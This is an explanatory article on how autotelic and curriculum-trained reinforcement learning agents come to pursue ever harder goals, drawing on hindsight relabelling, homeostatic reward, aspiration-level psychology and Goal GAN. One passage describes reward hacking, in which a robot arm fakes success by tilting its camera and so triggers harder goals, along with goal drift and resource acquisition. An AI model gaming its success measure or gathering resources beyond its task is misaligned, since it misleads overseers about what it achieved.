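# Self-generated goal escalation in autotelic and automatic-curriculum reinforcement learning

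## Agents that choose their own goals

Self-generated goal escalation occurs when a learning agent's own success makes its later goals harder or broader. Some agents generate the goals they practise, while others are trained by a separate component that writes tasks and makes them harder as the agent improves. Both designs usually stop rewarding what the agent has mastered, so skill at one level leads to goals at the next. Engineers build these systems because an agent learns nothing from a task far beyond its ability, and because they cannot list in advance every skill a robot will need in an unfamiliar place. The designs also raise the theoretical question of whether such an agent's goals can ever be complete.

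### From one reward to many goals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the agent observes a state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training changes it to raise the expected total reward. Most algorithms also apply a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

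In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to move a small box to a target spot on a table. The state consists of the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the position and motion of the box. An action is a small movement of the gripper. The reward is −1 at every step when the box is away from the target and 0 when it is there. If the target never changes, the arm learns only to move the box to that one spot.

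A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input, next to the state, so a single policy can push the box to any spot someone names. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea of one agent with many goals to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. They define a goal as a compact description of the target, which the policy needs in order to act, paired with an achievement function, which measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has reached the target. For the arm, the description is a set of coordinates, and the achievement function checks whether the box lies within some tolerance of them. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a push as successful if the box ended less than 7 cm from the target.

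The goal space is the set of all goals the agent can express. Here it is a 30 cm square of table. Goals can also be images of the desired scene or sentences like "sort objects by size". Colas and colleagues also allow goals that consist of weights on several objectives, where the agent maximises the mixture and is never done. A pushing goal is satiable, meaning that the agent has nothing further to gain from it once the box is on the spot. Most goals in this literature are satiable.

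### One cycle of an autotelic agent

In Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments, the experimenters' program picked the target spots. An autotelic agent, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", generates and selects its own goals, pursues them, and computes its own reward for reaching them. Colas and colleagues give the general algorithm, and the arm can illustrate one iteration of it.

The arm begins with a policy that produces nearly random movements, an empty memory, and a goal sampler, the rule that picks the next goal. It observes where the box is, and the sampler draws a goal, such as a spot 20 cm to the left of the box. The policy takes that goal as an input and acts for a fixed number of steps. Early in training, the gripper clips a corner of the box, which turns a little and stops 15 cm short of the goal. The agent stores every step of the attempt in memory.

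With a yes-or-no reward, an attempt like this teaches the arm next to nothing, because every step earned −1. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried several rewards that grow as the box gets nearer, but the arm learned none of the tasks with any of them. They suggest that penalties for moving the box the wrong way may discourage exploration, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. Relabelling did work. The movements that failed to bring the box to the chosen spot still show how to bring it to the place where it stopped, so the agent stores the attempt a second time with that place as the goal, and this copy counts as a success. This is legitimate because the goal affects what the arm does but not how boxes slide. Relabelling requires that the agent can identify, from any state, a goal which that state satisfies. For the arm, this is the position of the box.

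In a toy problem where the agent flips bits one at a time to match a target pattern, a standard algorithm could handle at most 13 bits, but with relabelling it easily handled up to 50. On three tasks for the simulated arm (pushing a box, sliding a puck to a place out of reach, and lifting a box into the air), the learning algorithm solved none without relabelling and all of them almost perfectly with it. The arm also learned faster from a variety of goals than from a single one, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommended training on many goals even when only one matters. *GCHR* (2025) still describes relabelling as the way to get a dense learning signal from failed attempts.

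After relabelling, the agent computes its own rewards by running the achievement function over the stored steps. It uses these rewards to update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Then it updates the parts that deal with goals, ending with the sampler. Suppose the sampler tracks the success rate for each patch of the table. Once the arm reaches the near patches every time, the sampler can shift its draws towards the far edge. The choice of rule for this shift matters a good deal. The rule might favour goals of medium difficulty, or goals at which the arm has lately improved.

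Escalation enters at this step, although relabelling already produces a weak form of it. A flailing arm moves the box only to places that are easy to reach by accident. As the arm becomes more skilled, it moves the box to places that are harder to reach, so the goals in its memory get harder without any explicit rule. But the goals that Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their arm to pursue came from the same fixed distribution throughout. An autotelic agent with an adaptive sampler changes the goals it pursues as well as those in its memory.

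Autotelic agents vary widely in how much they learn for themselves. Colas and colleagues list four things such an agent might learn: how to represent goals, which goals are in the goal space, how to choose among them, and how to measure whether they have been achieved. An agent counts as autotelic even if it only chooses among goals and engineers supply the rest. An arm that only chooses goals within its 30 cm square cannot escalate beyond the edge of that square. An agent that also learns its goal space has no such obvious limit.

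### Two kinds of curiosity

Some agents reward themselves without having goals. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan distinguish knowledge-based from competence-based motivation. A knowledge-based reward compares what the agent predicted with what it observed. For example, the arm might receive a reward whenever the box slides in a way that the arm's internal model did not predict, and the calculation includes no target spot. A competence-based reward measures how fully the agent achieved a goal it set itself. Autotelic agents use competence-based rewards.

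Oudeyer and Kaplan observe that both typically lead to what they call adaptive motivation, in which the same situation has a different value at different moments in the agent's development. A slide that at first surprised the arm becomes predictable. Similarly, an easy push stops being worth practising, at least if the reward or the sampler depends on improvement. In both cases the source of reward changes because the agent has learned, which bears directly on escalation.

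### Generators inside and outside the learner

In classical reinforcement learning, the reward function is part of the environment. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes autotelic agents by placing both the reward function and the goal sampler inside the agent. Many training systems instead separate the task generator, which papers also call a teacher, proposer or challenger, from the solver that attempts the tasks. The two may be different neural networks.

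The same mathematics describes both arrangements. An automatic curriculum is a rule that changes which goals or tasks the learner practises as its performance changes. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a function that takes the history of past interactions and returns the next task. The function is chosen so that the learner does well on a set of target tasks after a given amount of training. The output may be a new goal in the same environment, a new starting position, a new opponent or a new environment.

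A more recent statement treats the curriculum as a decision process one level above the learner. In the version of Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, the state is the learner's current policy and the action is the task to train on next. Training on that task produces a new policy, which is the next state. The objective is the expected value of

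Σ w(m) · P(m),

where the sum runs over tasks m, P(m) is the learner's performance on task m after the last curriculum decision, and w(m) is the weight that task m carries. For the arm, with equal weights on every spot, this amounts to average performance over the table.

These formulas are the same whether or not the rule for picking tasks is part of the agent. The sampler is a teacher if the agent is only the arm's policy, but the arm is autotelic if the agent also includes the sampler and the achievement function. Colas and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Agent57, a game-playing system that selects, at the start of each episode, how to mix a curiosity reward with the game's own score. Its designers did not describe this as choosing a goal, but Agent57 is autotelic if the selection mechanism counts as part of the agent.

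There is still a substantive difference. Someone has to supply the weights w(m), and an engineer who wants the arm to hit one particular spot puts all the weight there and treats the other spots as practice. That curriculum ends when the arm hits the spot reliably. Colas and colleagues pose the problem for autotelic agents without any external reward function, and hence without target tasks. They concede that this makes the agents hard to evaluate, since no agreed test exists for an agent that develops its own repertoire. External generators can also lack a target. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) lists, alongside autotelic methods, systems such as POET and XLand that expand the range of environments a learner meets. Whether there is a fixed target therefore seems to matter more for boundedness than where the generator is.

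The formalism also applies to agents built on language models. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives such an agent a goal in ordinary language, conditions its policy on that goal and the interaction history, and rewards it with 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This setup differs from the example of the arm and the box only in the wording of the goal and the scale of the reward.

### A reward that runs out

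A contrasting design comes from the study of animals. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out to explain how an animal could learn, by reward, to keep its temperature or blood sugar steady. Each internal variable has a set-point, the value at which the body tries to hold it. The drive measures how far the variables lie from their set-points. If hᵢ is the current value of variable i and cᵢ its set-point, the drive is

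D(H) = (Σ |cᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where H stands for the internal state as a whole and the constants n and m shape the curve. With both equal to 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it brings about, D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁). An action that raises the drive earns a negative reward.

Suppose the arm runs on a battery with a set-point of 80 percent charge, and its drive is the absolute difference between its charge and 80. The battery starts at 50, so the starting drive is 30. Charging to 70 gives a reward of 20. Pushing boxes then lowers the charge to 60, for a reward of −10, and charging to 80 gives another 20. These rewards total 30, which equals the starting drive. If the arm keeps charging to 90, it gets another −10. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) explain in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that food rewards a hungry animal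 but punishes one that is already at or past its set-point.

The match between the total and the starting drive is no accident of the numbers. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode of k steps add up to

[D(H₀) − D(H₁)] + [D(H₁) − D(H₂)] + … + [D(Hₖ₋₁) − D(Hₖ)] = D(H₀) − D(Hₖ).

Every drive between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these terms cancel and the total is the starting drive minus the final drive. The final drive is a distance and cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed D(H₀), whatever the arm does and however long the episode lasts.

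Keramati and Gutkin regard the cancellation as a problem for an animal. If only the endpoints count, a policy that lets the battery run nearly flat before recharging scores as well as one that goes straight to 80 percent. Discounting solves this problem. They show that, for any path that ends at the set-point, the discounted total equals D(H₀) minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the drives along the way. An agent that maximises reward therefore also minimises its deviations, and goes to the set-point early. The ceiling still holds, because the term that discounting introduces can only lower the total.

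A cap on total reward does not limit how much the arm does, however. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) points out that in the original model the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent could reach its set-point once and then rest forever. In the paper's version, the internal state also drifts by itself, as a real battery drains, so the agent has to keep acting to stay near the set-point. The undiscounted sum of rewards still cancels, provided that the drain counts as a loss before the refill counts as a gain. If only the refills counted, the total could grow forever.

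Homeostatic agents and autotelic agents both compute their rewards internally, but Oudeyer and Kaplan warn against equating "internal" with "intrinsic". Their standard example of a motivation that is internal but not intrinsic is looking for food to keep the body in balance. They also report the psychologist Robert White's 1959 objection to treating exploration as a drive like hunger. Exploration does not respond to a disturbance in the body, so its dynamics are not homeostatic. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge a similar limit in their own theory, which applies only to rewards that depend on a regulatory system, and they leave the reward of novelty as an open challenge. Yoshida and colleagues see homeostatic motivation and curiosity as complementary, with curiosity helping a homeostatic agent to explore.

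If the autotelic arm receives a reward of 1 for each success and 0 otherwise, each goal yields at most 1. After that, the goal gives no further reward, just as the homeostatic arm gets none once its battery is full. But the sampler draws another goal in the next episode, so after a thousand episodes the autotelic arm may have collected a total reward of 1,000. The homeostatic arm's total is capped at D(H₀), which is fixed at the start, while the autotelic arm's total has no such cap.

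Total reward alone is not a reliable test of boundedness, because it depends on the scoring. Under the scoring used by Andrychowicz and colleagues, each step away from the target scores -1 and success scores 0, so the same arm could behave identically forever and its total would never rise above zero. A better test is whether the agent can reach a state in which no available action would gain it anything more. The homeostatic arm can reach such a state and stay there if its battery holds its charge. The autotelic arm reaches one whenever the box arrives at the chosen spot, but leaves it when the sampler picks the next goal. If the sampler also retires goals the arm has mastered, the next goal is likely to be harder. This raises the question of what happens to boundedness when an agent can satisfy each of its goals but keeps replacing them.

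## Rising targets and fixed set-points

An agent can keep replacing its goals without escalating. For example, a robot arm could push an object among the same ten spots in the middle of a table forever, and the thousandth push would be no harder than the first. Escalation is a rise in difficulty or scope caused by the agent's own success, so a claim of escalation needs evidence of both the rise and its cause.

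Measuring the rise requires a difficulty scale that stays fixed while the agent learns. Distance from the box works fairly well. The arm's current failure rate is unsuitable because every spot gets easier by that measure as the arm improves. For tasks without a natural scale, an engineer can save an early copy of the agent and use the copy's failure rate, at least until the tasks become so hard that the copy fails them all.

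It is harder to establish whether success causes the targets to rise. If an engineer moves the target 1 cm farther away every hour, the arm may well be succeeding as the targets rise, but they would rise even if it missed every time. A proper test would run the same training twice, giving the sampler the true record of results in one run and a false record of failures in the other. If the targets rise only with the true record, success is causing the rise.

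### What can escalate

In the simplest case, the goals get harder within a fixed goal space, as when the arm moves on from the near patches of its square to the far edge.

The goal space can also grow. Suppose the arm's goals are at first positions on the table, and it learns to represent the height of boxes once it can push them reliably. It can then set itself the goal of holding a box 10 cm in the air, which it could not represent before. Nobody has fixed a hardest goal in advance, although the arm's reach still limits what it can achieve.

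Finally, success can change the rule that determines which goals are worth pursuing. A robot arm that favours spots it hits half the time follows the same rule however far out those spots move. The rule would change if a run of successes led the arm to favour spots that no other arm can reach. Such a change counts as escalation only if the new targets are harder or broader, so giving up accuracy for speed may not qualify. Whether the rule has changed also depends partly on how it is described. If the switch follows a standing instruction, such as "after 100 successes, start competing with other arms", one could say that this instruction is the rule and that it never changed.

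Reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured, is one of several other failures that can look like escalation. The arm might tilt its camera so that the box appears to be on the target, and its targets need not change. But hacking can set off escalation, because the sampler counts the false successes as mastery and moves on to harder spots.

Goal drift is the gradual movement of an agent's goals away from its original ones, perhaps as a side effect of further training. If a robot arm's goals slowly shift toward the left half of the table, they have drifted, but its pushes are no more difficult, and the shift need not have resulted from success.

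An agent may also gather resources to pursue a goal that stays the same. For example, the arm might acquire a second battery to keep pushing boxes to one spot. Harder goals may require more resources too, which is one reason to ask whether escalation is dangerous.

### Aspirations that follow performance

Psychologists studied self-set targets long before engineers built agents that had them. Kurt Lewin, Tamara Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears reviewed the early experiments in their 1944 chapter *Level of Aspiration*. In a typical experiment, someone tries a task such as throwing rings at a peg, learns the score, announces a target for the next attempt, and tries again. The experimenter measures the difference between the new target and the last score. People tended to raise their target after reaching it and lower it after falling short, though there were many exceptions. The procedures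 varied a good deal, which makes the size of the effect hard to compare across experiments. *A Review of Procedural Variations in Level of Aspiration Studies* (Ricciuti, 1951) covers tasks ranging from physical coordination to verbal problems.

Lewin and his co-authors explained the choice of target as a trade-off. Success at a harder level is more attractive but less likely, and the person picks the level with the best balance, after allowing for the unpleasantness of failure. Targets can therefore rise as skill improves, even if the person values each success the same as before. For example, suppose a hit from 1, 2 or 3 metres is worth 1, 2 or 3 points of satisfaction, and a miss is worth 0. A beginner who hits 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time can expect 0.9, 1.0 and 0.6 points, and so chooses 2 metres. After practice, the hit rates rise to 95, 80 and 60 percent and the expected values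 to 0.95, 1.6 and 1.8, so the person chooses 3 metres.

Recent work examines what determines how much people revise their goals. Theobald and colleagues (2025), in *How much do people revise their goals*, describe a student who decides each day how many textbook pages to summarise and sometimes summarises more than planned. They found that self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task, was a central link between people's results and how they revised their goals. Schmidt (2012), in *The Setting of Personal Goals as a Bayesian Calibration Process*, notes earlier findings that people often revise goals to shrink the gap between goal and performance.

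Closing the gap between a goal and performance can itself raise the goal. If the student planned to summarise 20 pages and summarised 25, a new goal of 25 removes the gap, but it only follows her performance. A new goal of 30 would open a gap in the other direction, with her performance below the goal. Two schools of psychology disagreed about whether people routinely set goals above what they have already achieved.

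### Simon's moving threshold

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) applied the psychologists' term "aspiration level" to economic choice. Simon objected to the standard assumption that people compare all their options and choose the best, because there was no evidence that anyone performs these calculations in situations of any complexity. He proposed a simpler payoff with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and the aspiration level was the boundary between them. A person selling a house might count anything over $15,000 as satisfactory and take the first such offer. This way of choosing is now called satisficing.

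Searching for a good enough option instead of the best one can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. When he searched only for a clearly winning position, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two test positions.

If a fixed threshold is too high, however, no option qualifies, and if it is too low, many do and the theory does not determine which one the person takes. Simon therefore let the threshold change over a series of choices, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. He called this a "vague principle" and left its exact form open, adding that the upward and downward adjustments were probably not symmetrical. Over time the threshold should settle where roughly one option qualifies. The falls matter as much as the rises because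 they guarantee that a satisfactory option exists.

Simon also described a second way to adjust, in which an organism that cannot find a satisfactory option keeps its threshold and considers more options. He thought more persistent organisms would rely more on this. Because the range of options grows only after failure, this is not escalation by the definition used here, though an observer who saw only the widening search might mistake it for ambition.

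### When a satisficer approaches a maximiser

A satisficer whose threshold rises after each success may or may not become a maximiser, depending on the rule for raising the threshold. Suppose a dealer sells many similar houses and receives offers one at a time, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. The dealer starts with a threshold of $15,000, takes the first offer that meets it, and then uses that price as the threshold for the next house, so the threshold never falls.

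Each accepted offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between the current threshold and $20,000, so a sale halves the remaining gap on average. The expected gap is $5,000 at the start, $2,500 after one sale and about $5 after ten. With unlimited time, the threshold gets arbitrarily close to $20,000, and the dealer's prices become those of a maximiser. But the waits between sales grow longer, and when the gap is $5, only one offer in 2,000 is high enough. If offers had no upper limit, the threshold would keep rising without converging.

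Small changes to the rule prevent the convergence. If the dealer raises the threshold by $1,000 after the first sale and halves the increase after each later sale, the increases add up to at most $2,000. The threshold never passes $17,000, even though every sale raises it and better offers keep coming in.

Simon's downward adjustment has a similar effect. Suppose the threshold goes up by u after an offer that meets it and down by v after one that doesn't. If p is the probability that an offer meets the threshold, the average movement is zero when

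p · u = (1 − p) · v, or p = v/(u + v).

If upward and downward steps are equal, p is one half and the threshold stays near $15,000, because half the offers exceed that amount. If upward steps are nine times as large, p is 0.1 and the threshold stays near $19,000. This satisficer gets close to the maximum only if failure barely lowers its aspirations.

In an appendix, Simon also derived the best threshold for a maximiser who has limited time to sell and knows the distribution of future offers. Each day's threshold equals the price the seller can expect if the house does not sell that day and all later thresholds are optimal. Suppose our dealer has one house, four days and one offer a day. On the last day the dealer will accept any offer, and the average offer is $15,000, so that is the threshold for the third day. Following this rule, the dealer can expect $16,250 at the start of the third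 day, which becomes the threshold for the second. The same calculation gives a threshold of about $16,950 for the first day.

A seller who maximises the expected price uses a threshold, as a satisficer does, and lowers it as time runs out. An aspiration that only rose would do worse. Simon added that real sellers lack the information to compute this threshold, so they start high, watch the offers, and adjust until they accept one.

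### Do people create discrepancies or remove them?

Simon's threshold moves in both directions and tends towards a balance. The psychologist Albert Bandura thought balance was the wrong picture of human motivation. In *Social Cognitive Theory of Self-Regulation* (1991), he criticised negative-feedback theories, in which a person acts only to remove a discrepancy between performance and a standard. He argued that such a process, in which "matching a standard begets inertness", does not describe people.

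In his account, people create a discrepancy by adopting a goal above their current performance, then work to remove it. Once they reach the goal, those with a strong sense of efficacy generally set a higher one. He also pointed out that someone who beats a standard is more likely to raise it than to ease off until performance drops back to it. His evidence included an experiment with Daniel Cervone in which people with a goal put in more effort before they received any feedback, so they could not have been responding to a reported shortfall. Neither goals nor feedback alone had a lasting effect, but the combination raised motivation substantially.

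Control theorists, the main targets of this criticism, answered that a person contains many feedback loops, and that the output of one can be the standard of another. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Bill Powers and colleagues, 2011) describes a hierarchy of loops that operate in parallel and in layers. *Control Theory* (Mary Powers, 1994) stresses that the reference state, the value a loop tries to match, is not fixed. The loops that drive the muscles receive constantly changing reference signals from the level above, which receives its own from a higher level. Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, whom Bandura also criticised, use the same kind of hierarchy for personal goals. A broad aim, such as being a good pianist, sets the standard for this week's practice, and it may set a stricter one next week. A person who seems to be creating a discrepancy at the lower level may be removing one at a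 higher level.

Bandura anticipated this reply and conceded that an executive system placed on top of a feedback loop could keep changing the standard. But he insisted that to describe people, the executive would need forethought, emotional reactions to its own performance, a view of its own abilities, and the capacity to reconsider whether its standards were suitable. *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), which he wrote with Edwin Locke, still contrasts control theory's focus on reducing discrepancies with their own theory, in which people also produce them.

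In *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation*, Phillips, Hollenbeck and Ilgen studied how often people set goals above their past performance. Participants did as many or as few problems as they liked on each of four intellectual tasks, over several trials. Setting goals above past performance was not uncommon, even after extensive practice. This counts against any version of control theory in which people simply adjust their goals to match their past performance, but not against the hierarchical version, which allows higher goals. The analysis also separated goal-driven discrepancies, which open when the goal rises, from performance-driven ones, which open when performance falls. Only goal-driven discrepancies involve escalation.

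The control theorist Jeffrey Vancouver, in *Response to Bandura*, argues that the two schools agree about self-set goals. Both predict that people who believe in their own ability will set higher goals and accept difficult ones. In his experiments with the code-breaking game Mastermind, such people were more willing to accept a difficult goal. The schools disagree about effort once the goal is in place. In those experiments, players who became more confident tended to do worse afterwards. Vancouver attributes this to their thinking less carefully about the clues from earlier guesses, and in one study he counted the resulting logical errors. Bandura dismissed the task as guesswork. Vancouver replied that players differed reliably in skill, and that their average confidence correlated with their average performance at 0.54.

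If Vancouver is right, success makes people more confident, which leads them to set a higher goal next time but put less effort into reaching it. This reduced effort would slow escalation, since complacent players fail more often. The theory doesn't guarantee that the two effects cancel.

### A constant success rate with a climbing target

A small model makes the hierarchical reply precise. Let s be an agent's skill and d the difficulty of its current target, both on the same fixed scale, and let the probability of success be

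p = 1/(1 + exp(d − s)).

If a regulator holds the success rate p at one half by adjusting the difficulty d, then 1 + exp(d − s) = 2. This means exp(d − s) = 1, which is true only when d = s.

Suppose skill and difficulty both start at 0, and the agent practises until its skill is 2. If the difficulty stayed at 0, the success rate would climb to about 88 percent. The regulator instead raises the difficulty to 2, and the rate returns to 50 percent. When skill reaches 5, so does difficulty. Someone who plotted only the success rate would see a flat line and might conclude that nothing was changing.

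The choice of one half is not essential. To hold the success rate at some other value q, the regulator needs

d = s + ln((1 − q)/q).

For a success rate of 80 percent, difficulty stays about 1.4 units below skill. Setting a higher success rate therefore lowers the target difficulty by a constant amount, but the target still rises one unit for every unit of skill.

A real regulator must respond to errors it observes. A simple one changes the difficulty after each round by k(p − 1/2), where p is the success rate and k sets how strongly the regulator reacts. If skill grows by a steady amount v per round, the difficulty keeps pace only if k(p − 1/2) = v, so the success rate settles at 1/2 + v/k. With k = 1 and v = 0.05, the agent succeeds 55 percent of the time and its target trails its skill by about 0.2. This small, persistent excess of success over one half pushes the target up, so the model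 meets the causal part of the definition of escalation.

The target stops rising if skill levels off. With skill capped at 5, a target set for a success rate of one half also stops at 5. If the agent loses skill, for example because its gripper wears out, the regulator lowers the target. A limited goal space also stops the escalation, but it prevents the regulator from holding the success rate at one half. If the hardest available target has difficulty 3 and skill reaches 5, the target stays at 3 and the success rate rises to 88 percent, because the regulator has no harder target to set.

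In control-theory terms, the upper loop measures the success rate and has a fixed set-point of one half. Its output is the target of the lower loop, which controls the movement of the box toward the chosen spot. When the arm improves and the success rate rises above one half, the upper loop corrects the discrepancy by setting a harder target, which creates a new discrepancy for the lower loop. Bandura's description fits the lower loop, and the control theorists' description fits the upper one. The upper loop uses only a subtraction and a multiplication, so escalation does not depend on the forethought or self-evaluation that Bandura required of an executive, though these may well matter in people.

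In this model, a fixed set-point does not prevent targets from rising. If the agent received a homeostatic reward for keeping its success rate p near 1/2, with the drive defined as the distance of p from 1/2, its total undiscounted reward could never exceed 1/2. The difficulty of its targets would still rise for as long as its skill did.

None of this shows that people hold their success rate constant. If control theorists can add a higher loop every time goals rise, their theory can explain any behaviour, so they need to name the regulated variable in advance. An experimenter could then test the theory by making a task suddenly harder for someone who had settled at a success rate of one half, and seeing whether that person lowered the target until the rate recovered. Regulation is easier to judge in some training algorithms for artificial agents, because their designers specify the range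 in which the success rate should stay.

### Agents that reward themselves less as they expect more

Rising standards might also help an agent to learn. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested this with simulated agents whose reward depended on more than the task. The reward was

f = w₁ · r + w₂ · (r − Q) + w₃ · (r − ρ),

where r is the reward from the task itself. Q is the agent's current estimate of how good the chosen action is in its present state, so the middle term shrinks as the agent comes to expect what it gets. The aspiration level ρ is a standard that the designer supplies. For each environment, the researchers searched over the three weights and ρ for the combination that earned the most task reward over the agent's lifetime.

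Most of the experiments used a grid with walls, traps and one square of food worth 1 point per visit. In the simplest version, the agent could stay on the food after finding it. In another, each visit sent the agent to a random square, and in a third the food moved every 1,250 steps. The averages below are for the best agent of each type on a 7 × 7 grid.

| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Comparison with ρ only | Expectation and comparison |
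|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moved after each visit | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made the agent prefer squares it hadn't tried. With ρ at 0.95, every visit to an empty square gives −0.95, so the agent soon values the squares it has tried below untried ones, whose estimated value is still 0. It keeps moving to new squares until it finds the food, where it receives 0.05 per step and stays. An agent that learns from the task reward alone has no such preference and finds the food mostly by chance.

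Expectation was most useful when the food moved. In a four-square version of the problem, the agent with only the task reward learned to value the food square at 100, and it took a long time to unlearn this after the food had gone. The agent with comparison valued the square at 5, and the agent with both comparison and expectation valued it at about 1, so these two agents left the square much sooner.

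High aspiration levels hurt performance when rewards were rare. On a 13 × 13 grid that sent the agent elsewhere after each visit to the food, an agent with comparison alone scored 103, while one that also had expectation scored 130. The cause was visible in a simplified version that always returned the agent to the starting area. The agent passed through that area so often, each time falling short of the aspiration level ρ, that its estimate of the area's value became very low. It then took needless detours near the food, apparently because eating led straight back to the start. Lowering the aspiration level by 10 percent halfway through the agent's life raised its score from 132 to 145.

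Dubey and colleagues then tested a simpler problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with random payoffs. When each option's average payoff stayed constant, the best schedule raised the aspiration level from 2 to 3.5 over the first 200 steps and held it there. The agent using this schedule scored 4,796, compared with 4,649 for a fixed aspiration level and 4,384 for the task reward alone. A standard algorithm that favours uncertain options scored highest, at 4,876. When the ten options were nearly equal, comparison brought no gain and only left the agents less satisfied.

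The best of the ten options gave an average reward of only 1, far below the aspiration level of 3.5. One of Simon's satisficers would have rejected all ten and then lowered its threshold. Dubey and colleagues' agents instead ranked the options by how far each fell short, and the repeated shortfalls led them to try the others.

An endlessly rising aspiration level worked best only in an environment that never stopped changing, where each option's average payoff drifted at random. The best schedule started the level at 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 at every step. It earned 34,609, against 32,220 for the task reward alone and 30,880 for a fixed level. The standard deviations were around 10,000, so luck in how the payoffs drifted mattered far more than the schedule. The agent's own reward, which the researchers treat as a rough stand-in for happiness, fell steadily even as the agent collected more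 task reward.

These agents do not escalate in the strict sense. The designer chose the schedule for ρ by searching over many schedules, and the chosen schedule would have run the same way even if the agent had failed throughout. The expectation term responds to the agent's success, but it lowers the reward for the same result without changing the task's difficulty. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that their agents did not set their own reward, and they suggest studying agents that learn to set their own aspiration levels.

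## Choosing goals of medium difficulty

Many training algorithms choose the next goal based on the learner's past results, often treating a goal as worth practising while the learner sometimes reaches it and sometimes misses. As practice makes these goals easy, the learner needs harder ones, so difficulty follows skill, as it did in the model of a regulator that holds the success rate at one half.

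### Why certain success and certain failure teach little

An arm might get a reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Policy gradient methods, a common family of learning algorithms, compare each attempt's reward with the average for that goal. They make the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, in proportion to the difference.

If the arm hits 50 times in 100 attempts, each hit is 0.5 above the average and each miss is 0.5 below it. The sizes of these differences add up to 50. With only 2 hits, each hit is 0.98 above the average and each miss is 0.02 below it, for a total of about 4. With no hits, or with 100, every result equals the average and the policy doesn't change. For n attempts and a success rate of p, the total is 2np(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

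Relabelling weakens the argument against hard goals, because an attempt that misses its goal still counts as a success at some other goal. The argument against easy goals depends on the reward. If the reward falls with every step, an arm that always reaches its goal can still learn to reach it sooner. The formula also measures only the size of the changes to the policy, and large changes are useless if the outcomes were due to chance.

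### Goal GAN's band of success rates

*Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes training under this rule as two alternating phases. The agent practises a working set of goals, and then the algorithm revises the set to suit the agent's new ability. The framework comes from Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, whose system, Goal GAN, aims to practise only the goals in the set

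{g : R_min ≤ R^g(π) ≤ R_max}.

Here R^g(π) is the probability that policy π reaches goal g within the time limit. The researchers set the limits on this probability at 0.1 and 0.9. The lower limit ensures that the agent gets some reward to learn from, and the upper limit stops it from repeating goals it has mastered.

The system proposes goals with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The discriminator learns to tell whether a goal is inside the band. The generator turns random numbers into goals and learns to produce ones that the discriminator classifies as inside it. After each block of practice, the system measures how often the agent reached each goal and trains both networks on the new results. A third of the practice goals come from a store of earlier ones, so that the agent does not forget how to reach them.

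In the main experiments, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant had 500 steps to walk to a chosen point, either in an open 10-metre square or in a U-shaped maze. It received a reward only on arrival. When its practice goals were drawn evenly from the whole space, the ant learned very slowly because it could not yet reach most of them. When the researchers added a penalty for distance from the goal, it learned to stand still. The ant learned faster with Goal GAN than with any rival method. In the open square, the practice goals formed a ring around the starting point, and the ring grew as the ant learned to walk farther.

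A second generator helps to separate escalation from mere expansion. The researchers trained it on every goal the ant had attempted, including those outside the band. Random noise still spread the generator's goals outwards, but the spread did not depend on the ant's success, and the ant learned less well.

The band is a coarse filter because most goals got at most four attempts before the system judged them. After four attempts, the observed success rate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so limits of 0.1 and 0.9 accept any goal with at least one success and one failure. A goal that the ant reaches 95 percent of the time has about a 19 percent chance of being accepted as medium difficulty. This is why Florensa and colleagues could move the lower limit anywhere below 0.25, or the upper one anywhere above 0.75, with almost no effect. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration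 in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a version in which a separate network predicts the success rate.

Goal GAN stops escalating when it runs out of goals of medium difficulty. In a maze with several routes, a simple moving point's average success rate over all reachable goals rose from 1 percent at the first iteration to 53 percent after 10 iterations, 78 percent after 30 and 98 percent after 100. By then, almost no harder goals were left to propose. Escalation would end even without walls, because a simulated ant can walk only a limited distance in 500 steps.

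### Alice and Bob

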